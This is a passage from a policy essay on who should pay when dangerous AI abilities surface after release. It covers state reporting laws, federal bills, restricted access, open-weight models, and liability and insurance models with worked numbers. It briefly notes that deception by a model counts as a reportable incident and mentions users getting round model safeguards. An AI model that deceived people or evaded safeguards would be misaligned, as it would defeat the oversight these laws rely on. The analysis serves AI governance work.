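Deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm, and it concerns the model's behavior, not abilities that users discover. A developer that learned of the biological discovery would therefore not have to report it in California or New York until somebody was hurt. The 24-hour rule wouldn't change this, because it applies only after a critical safety incident. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois definitions as closely following those of the other two states, so the same is probably true in Illinois.

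The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some serious harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a newly discovered ability to cause $2 billion in damage but directed the model throughout, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. By comparison, a drug maker must report a single patient's serious reaction if it isn't on the label.

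Both legislatures evidently wanted more than this. They declared that incident reports would help the government when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But under the definition they adopted, the government will usually hear about such a capability only after it has done great damage.

### How a company's own promises become enforceable

The state laws affect discovered abilities indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In New York, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. If a company promises in its framework to retest a model after a serious discovery, the state can enforce that promise. But there is little to enforce if the company writes only that it "may" retest, so the laws give companies a reason to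 avoid firm commitments.

The Illinois audits have a similar limit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as compliance audits. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but would have less reason to object if the company had never promised to run it.

Companies can also choose which of their documents the law applies to. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's SB 53, so its optional tests appear in the enforceable document. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. California requires Anthropic to follow the compliance framework, but not every promise in the voluntary policy.

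Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that confirmed the biological discovery and then told customers that its model couldn't help with such weapons would probably break this rule. The rule doesn't clearly require the company to volunteer what it has learned. The developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but a user's better scaffold doesn't trigger this duty because it doesn't modify the model.

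Members of the public can report incidents to the authorities in California and New York, but those authorities are only required to review reports from developers. New York's law gives injured people no new right to sue, and a developer can still argue that someone else caused the harm.

A better rule would require a confidential report once a developer reasonably believes that a released model has reached a level its own framework treats as catastrophic. This would cover the biological discovery without flooding officials with reports of harmless ones, such as piano repair. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so reporting a dangerous method to the state need not make it public. The main drawback is that a company might avoid investigating claims so that it has nothing to report. Counting the reporting deadline from the point of reasonable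 belief, as New York does, would make that harder.

Anthropic's proposal for federal law wouldn't fill the gap. Anthropic recommends that developers publish a new system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, when they "add a major new capability". That wouldn't cover a capability that a user found later but that was there at release, because the developer didn't add it. New York may be the most likely state to change its rules, because from 2028 its new AI office must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law. California's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of an incident.

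### Federal approval and monitoring

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the federal government a larger role. None had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

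Requiring government approval before release would stop some dangerous models, but government testers, like the developer's, can't try a scaffold that nobody has written yet. Evaluators inside the company could be more useful after release if they had the right to rerun tests whenever someone reported a credible discovery. A power to block models would also help with hosted models if it covered those already in use, but it would do much less about open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

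### Letting a few people in first

A company can also limit who can make discoveries. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets people who verify their identity and do defensive security work make requests that OpenAI restricts for others.

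OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, which depends on the claim that the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm. In 2024 Anthropic planned to judge applicants for looser safeguards by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. These checks can make it easier to identify someone who misuses the model, but a verified employee may still turn to crime or have their password stolen.

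A restricted release can work as a large test before general release. Suppose a dangerous result appears on average once in 1,000 attempts at a hacking task, and 50 organisations each make 200 attempts. Over those 10,000 attempts, the result will almost certainly appear, and the developer will know who got it. But the release tests only the tasks that the organisations try. Security teams looking for software flaws are unlikely to give the model a tenant's old emails, so a restricted release would probably have missed the clerk's trick.

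It also leaves out some people who need access. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may need a powerful model as much as a bank does, yet have no way to get on the list. And the advantage lasts only while attackers lack a comparable model, but tests by AISLE and Vidoc suggest that public models could already do part of what Mythos did.

### When nobody can take the model back

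A developer can't recall an open-weight model because each copy runs without contacting the developer. Websites that search for exact copies of a banned model may also miss fine-tuned ones, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Google DeepMind cites the risk that people will remove safeguards as a reason to protect the weights of its most dangerous models.

The developer therefore has to do most of its work before release. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats releasing a model's weights as a reason to reassess the model, and calls for tests of fine-tuned versions, like those the company ran on gpt-oss. A developer can also try to keep the model from acquiring a dangerous ability.

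Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data in October 2026, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33% on the same test. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November.

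The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. This is most likely because hacking depends heavily on general skills such as reading code, planning and correcting mistakes, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the model much less useful to programmers. A determined user might recover part of the lost ability by fine-tuning the model on hacking material or by making more attempts. If attempts were independent and every task had the same 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time.

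The score doesn't show which tasks the model lost. If they were the most dangerous ones, the removal may have done more good than the 9.5-point drop suggests. It probably also made misuse slightly harder for beginners, who can't easily fine-tune a model. But it left a capable hacking model that Moonshot can no longer withdraw. Before publishing the weights, the company should therefore have been prepared to accept the risks of a model that scores 81%, and of whatever capabilities users can add to it.

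Releases like this can also lead developers to weaken the safeguards on hosted models. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models have the same dangerous ability and weaker protection. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a similar situation, but only if it announces the change, keeps stronger protection than the other developer and judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Once a rival fixes or withdraws a hosted model, that model is no longer a reason to weaken safeguards, but an open-weight model can remain one for as long as people keep copies.

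## Ways to divide the cost, with a worked example

Testing, warnings and withdrawal will sometimes fail. When they do, the former tenant bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else. There are four common grounds for making another party pay: it knew about the danger or could easily have found out, it could have prevented the harm, it profited from the activity, or it can afford to pay.

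### Four grounds that point to different parties

The clerk knew what he wanted the address for. Halden didn't know about the trick until the forum reader reported it, but might have found it by testing. Knowledge has to include what a party should have found out, as it does for drug makers in California. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that developers are best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour but currently have the least incentive to try. Rane would assign responsibility according to how responsibly each party acted on what it could have known. Developers would get credit for publishing independent tests and for reviewing new uses of a model they had already tested.

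When liability depends on who could have prevented the harm, it often falls on someone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a rule from the economist Steven Shavell, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, any of them that faces no liability will tend to do too little. The clerk could have prevented the stalking at no cost, but the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a man set on stalking. Postern is a better party to hold liable, since it could have changed its assistant without affecting Halden's other customers.

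The argument from profit is that a firm will do too much of a risky activity if it keeps the gains while other people bear the losses. By this reasoning, both Postern, which sells the assistant, and Halden, which charges Postern for using the model, should pay. But profit is a poor guide to how much each should pay. Halden may have earned less than a dollar from the clerk's search, and it would earn nothing directly from a model it gave away.

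If the cost goes to whoever is most able to pay, the largest company will usually bear it. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) think his reasoning extends to most AI companies, in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. The AI LEAD Act, the Senate's product liability bill, would sometimes make a deployer pay for the same reason. Drug & Device Law (2025) explains that if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and then try to recover the money. Ability to pay can't be enough by itself, though, because the woman could then claim compensation from any rich person, including one who had nothing to do with the harm.

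In her case, dividing the cost by knowledge puts it first on the clerk, by prevention on Postern, by profit on Postern and Halden, and by ability to pay on Halden. Once Halden has the forum reader's report, dividing it by knowledge or prevention puts some of the cost on Halden too.

When ordinary people divide the fault for a harm, they seem to consider who should or could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented incidents involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They said whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it, and then divided the fault. Where two parties had both caused the harm, the one with more of a duty or ability to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares at random would have given 58%.

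About 36% of the participants also assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user, not just to the company that had deployed the system. Much of this came from raising everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% of the answers the victim's or user's share rose by more than that proportion. A real jury that did the same could reduce a victim's compensation because of something the AI did. The invented cases all involved unintentional harm, so the results may not apply to a deliberate stalker.

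### When the operator pays

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, uses a mathematical model to compare holding an AI system's developer liable with holding its operator liable. The operator is a professional who uses the system to make a decision that could harm other people.

Suppose an engineer could earn $4 million by building a bridge to a cheap design. There is a 30% chance that the design is unsafe, in which case it will do $20 million of harm to other people and $4 million of damage to her reputation. An AI tool tells her that the design is safe. The tool is reliable half the time and otherwise guesses, so its approval lowers the chance of an unsafe design to 12.5%. For $200,000 she can check the tool's work, which exposes 80% of its guesses. Apart from the tool's reliability, these numbers come from one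 of the paper's illustrations, read as millions of dollars. They give the engineer the following expected gains:

| | If the engineer pays for the harm | If the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Build without checking | $1.00 million | $3.50 million |
| Check, and build only if nothing looks wrong | $1.87 million | $2.37 million |

The engineer checks if she is liable, but if the developer is liable, she does better by building straight away, which makes everyone together $870,000 worse off. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability gives the operator the right incentives both to check the AI and to choose what to do. Developer liability distorts those choices and can make operators too cautious as well as too reckless. A professional with a lot of reputation to lose may check too much, or refuse to use a tool that would have helped.

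But operator liability also removes the developer's reason to improve the tool. Buyers can't see how much the developer has spent on accuracy, so they won't pay more for it. If the developer doesn't pay for the harm either, it spends nothing on accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better overall only when checking is worthwhile and the technology is of middling quality. Once the tool is good enough, developer liability is better. Dividing liability for the harm between the two would strengthen the operator's incentive but weaken the developer's. If buyers could see the tool's accuracy, operator liability would give both parties the right incentives, which is a good reason to publish test results.

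*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing firms. In this model, splitting an existing liability between the developer and the firms changes neither their spending on safety nor their profits, because the developer recovers its share through higher fees. This result is compatible with the previous one, though the two appear to differ, because Tsoy's firms know how much the developer has invested in safety when they negotiate the fee. Whom the law names as the payer matters less if customers can see what they are buying and have the money to pay for harm. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

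Several of De Chiara and colleagues' assumptions fail when a user discovers an unknown ability. Their model assumes everyone knows how likely the activity is to be dangerous, but Halden and Postern could not have estimated that likelihood for a trick they had never heard of. The model also assumes the harm comes from the AI being wrong, whereas the assistant gave the clerk the right address. A more accurate assistant would only have made the stalking easier, and the clerk had no reason to check its answer except to make sure he had the right house.

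De Chiara and colleagues also assume that both parties can pay in full, which the clerk can't. They accept that the best rule would change if either party couldn't, and they cite earlier work by Hay and Spier suggesting that manufacturers could cover whatever the user can't pay.

### When a developer does better by not testing

Suppose a model has an ability that could cause $10 million in harm. If the developer doesn't test for it, the chance of that harm is 4%. Testing costs $200,000 and lets the developer add a safeguard that reduces the chance to 1%. The expected harm falls from $400,000 to $100,000, a reduction of $300,000, so testing is worth its cost.

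Whether the developer tests depends on what the law makes it pay:

| Rule | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, if failing to test is always careless and testing ends liability | $400,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, if courts find fault 20% of the time without test records and 60% with them | $80,000 | $260,000 | No |

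In the last row, the developer pays $80,000 if it doesn't test the model (20% of $400,000) and $260,000 if it does (60% of $100,000, plus $200,000 for the tests). The developer therefore saves $180,000 by not testing, even though the tests would reduce the total loss to the developer and the public by $300,000, which is more than they cost.

Ramakrishnan explains that a company's records can help an injured person prove that the product caused the harm. They can also show that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to look for risks, but regulators often require them to test anyway.

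A bigger problem than the records in this example is that an untested developer so rarely pays. Even if courts never held the tests against the developer, testing would cost it $200,000, compared with $80,000 for not testing. Testing would be cheaper only if courts found fault in more than 65% of untested cases, or more than 50% if they gave tested developers complete protection.

There is some evidence that companies behave as they would if the 20% and 60% were realistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that after cyberattacks, companies and their insurers have buried investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. But Kierans and colleagues argue that good safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability, and cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said much the same. If courts found fault in 70% of cases without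 records and 10% with them, the developer would face $280,000 untested and $210,000 tested, so it would test. There have been too few judgments in AI cases to show which percentages are more realistic.

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability only a partial solution, because the injured person still has to prove that the model caused the harm. If the injured person could prove this 20% of the time without test records and 60% of the time with them, the developer would again expect to pay $80,000 without the records and $260,000 with them. Ramakrishnan adds that misuse of an open-weight model is often harder to trace than misuse of a hosted one, so a developer can face less liability for the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly addresses this, because a court can treat the choice to release the weights as careless in itself.

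### When the person liable can't pay

Suppose instead that only the user is liable, and he has only $1 million to lose. His expected cost is then $40,000 with an untested model and $10,000 with a tested one, so he would pay at most $30,000 extra for a tested model. That is a tenth of what testing is worth to the public and far less than the $200,000 that testing costs. The developer isn't liable, so it doesn't test. If the harm occurs, the victim recovers at most $1 million of her $10 million loss. A user who wants to cause the harm would pay nothing for a safeguard that stopped him.

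Hay and Spier's suggestion works well here. If the developer is strictly liable for the $9 million that the user can't pay, it faces costs of $360,000 without testing and $290,000 with testing, so it tests. The user still has his own money at stake.

A developer may be unable to pay too. Ramakrishnan imagines one with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose between three levels of precaution:

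| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

The public would want the comprehensive precautions, which reduce the expected damage from $2 billion to $200 million. Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic ones, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a better incentive, since taking more care can free it from liability. This works if courts require the advanced precautions, because the developer will pay $50 million for them to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive ones, the developer still does better to take basic precautions and risk bankruptcy.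 Ramakrishnan accepts that neither rule is enough for harm on this scale.

### Making it worthwhile to look

A law that requires testing can correct the incentive directly. In the $10 million example, a developer that expects courts to find fault 20% of the time saves $180,000 by not testing. If a regulator catches half of the developers that skip the test, a fine of more than $360,000 makes testing cheaper than skipping it. Legislators could also increase the damages for failing to investigate, as Ramakrishnan suggests. To have the same effect, courts would have to award more than 3.25 times the harm, or $32.5 million.

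Ramakrishnan prefers mandatory testing, with independent experts or officials checking that developers do it properly. A regulator can require developers to search a reasonable amount, with good tools and large budgets, in areas where a surprise would be dangerous, even though it can't list abilities that nobody has thought of.

Another approach is to protect companies that disclose what they find. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that this protection, called a safe harbour, could encourage developers to report risks early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It would protect them from lawsuits and from losing their accounts if they followed set rules and disclosed flaws responsibly. Protecting these researchers seems clearly worthwhile, because outsiders find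 things that developers miss, and developers could promise most of the protection by contract without waiting for a law.

Protecting the developer itself is more questionable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would free developers that join an oversight scheme from tort liability for users' misuse, perhaps only for harms below a limit such as $500 million in property damage. Under that scheme, the former tenant would have no tort claim against Halden, however careless Halden had been. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate. In the example, offering immunity to developers that test wouldn't even lead Halden to test, since $200,000 is still more than $80,000. A narrower rule would bar courts from using a promptly disclosed test result as proof of carelessness. It would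 take less away from victims, but it would work only if the law also required the test.

Insurance can help when the liable party can't pay for all the harm. A user with $1 million has no reason to buy $10 million of cover, because he will never pay the other $9 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) concludes that insurance has to be compulsory for such people, and cites studies in which compulsory cover helped with environmental damage. If the user in the example had to buy full cover, a fair premium would be $400,000 with an untested model and $100,000 with a tested one. He would then be willing to pay up to $300,000 more for the tested model, which is the full value of the test.

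This works only if the insurer can find out what the developer tested. Compulsory cover also suits firms such as Postern better than people such as the clerk, partly because insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate crimes. Insurers may not offer enough cover for the largest disasters. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the damage itself.

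A duty can also begin when the developer receives a credible report. Suppose that, without any testing, user reports arrive in time to cut the expected harm from $400,000 to $200,000, for little more than the cost of checking them. Adding the $200,000 test would then save only another $150,000, so it would no longer be worth its cost. For harms that start small and that people are likely to report, a monitored reporting address may be a better use of money than more testing. It would be a very poor substitute for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because the first sign of that ability might be an attack.

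Companies could respond by making sure they never receive notice. But an outside report is harder to hide than an internal test, because the person who sent it has a copy. *Operational Agency* (2026) would also treat a developer as knowing about any risk recorded in its own logs or assessments. That is fair, but it gives companies a reason to keep fewer logs, so the law would have to specify which logs they must keep.

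### Three routes to the same address

The best division of responsibility also depends on how the user got the result. Suppose the clerk could have found the woman's address with a clever prompt in an ordinary chat window, with Postern's search assistant, or with an open-weight model that a hobbyist had modified to trace people.

| Ground | Prompt on a hosted model | Someone else's scaffold | Modified open-weight model |
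|---|---|---|---|
| Knew or could cheaply have known | The user, and the developer once it has a report or clear logs | The downstream developer | The person who modified it |
| Could have prevented the harm | The user and the developer | The downstream developer, then the developer | The modifier and the user, or the developer before release |
| Profited | The developer | The downstream developer, and the developer through fees | Perhaps nobody |
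| Can pay | The developer | The developer, and perhaps the downstream developer | The developer, if anyone |

**A prompt on a hosted model.** The case against the user is strongest here, because the clerk chose the victim, wrote the prompt and hid his purpose. *Operational Agency* suggests that a user who deliberately gets round good safeguards may break the chain of responsibility back to the developer, though not always.

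The best argument for holding Halden responsible is that only Halden could have blocked the trick for every account at once. This argument is persuasive once Halden has received a report, or if its safeguards were poor, but much weaker if the clerk was the first person to try the trick and his request looked innocent.

If Postern only resold access through a plain chat window, it did little to create the ability. But it sold the service to letting agencies and knew that their staff held tenants' old emails, which Halden may not have known. Postern should therefore be responsible for spotting warning signs that only someone familiar with the trade would recognise, such as an agency employee repeatedly asking about people who have moved out.

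**Another company's scaffold.** If the model can find the address only after Postern adds a search loop, responsibility should start with Postern. Postern designed the combination of model and search loop, earns money from it, and can test one product for one trade far more cheaply than Halden can test thousands of possible products.

Halden's best defence is that it couldn't have predicted this scaffold, but it could have tested the model with a few common search loops. Halden also knows more about the model than Postern does. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream developers may not have enough information about a model to find the risks they are adding. Because these firms are numerous and varied, the researchers would put duties on the original developers first, and regulate downstream firms only where those firms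 could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That makes sense for rules that regulators have to enforce in advance, but a court deciding who pays for one injury can look at what Postern built.

If Postern has only $1 million, holding it alone responsible would weaken its incentive, just as it weakened the user's. Halden should then cover the rest if it was also careless. Developers might try to avoid this by making customers waive claims against them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability to its customers.

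The clerk still answers for the stalking. The argument for giving him a larger share of the blame is strongest if he switched off Postern's safeguards. If the assistant offered to find the woman before he asked, much more of the blame belongs to Postern.

If the clerk used **a modified open-weight model**, the hobbyist who trained it to trace people bears the most responsibility after the clerk. He chose the training examples, knew what they were for and could have tested the model before sharing it. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, an outsider's change counts as a substantial alteration if, among other conditions, it materially changes what the model can do, as the hobbyist's did. He would be less responsible if he had trained the model for something harmless, such as sorting addresses, and the clerk had discovered that it could also trace people.

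The best case against the clerk is that he ran the model on his own computer, which gave him more control than in either of the other situations. The case against Halden is that it made an irreversible choice knowing that people would modify the model. If a cheap test of a fine-tuned copy would have revealed a serious danger, Halden should answer for not running it. But if the hobbyist supplied most of the ability, or if Halden tested carefully and the remaining risk was small compared with the benefits of release, it is hard to say what Halden did wrong.

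The woman may then have nobody worth suing. The clerk is poor, the hobbyist may be anonymous, and Halden, the only company with money, may have behaved reasonably. Making Halden pay anyway could discourage useful releases. A public compensation fund would avoid that, and governments could finance it with a levy on large developers. But a flat levy would do little to make developers more careful, so governments would also have to require testing before release.
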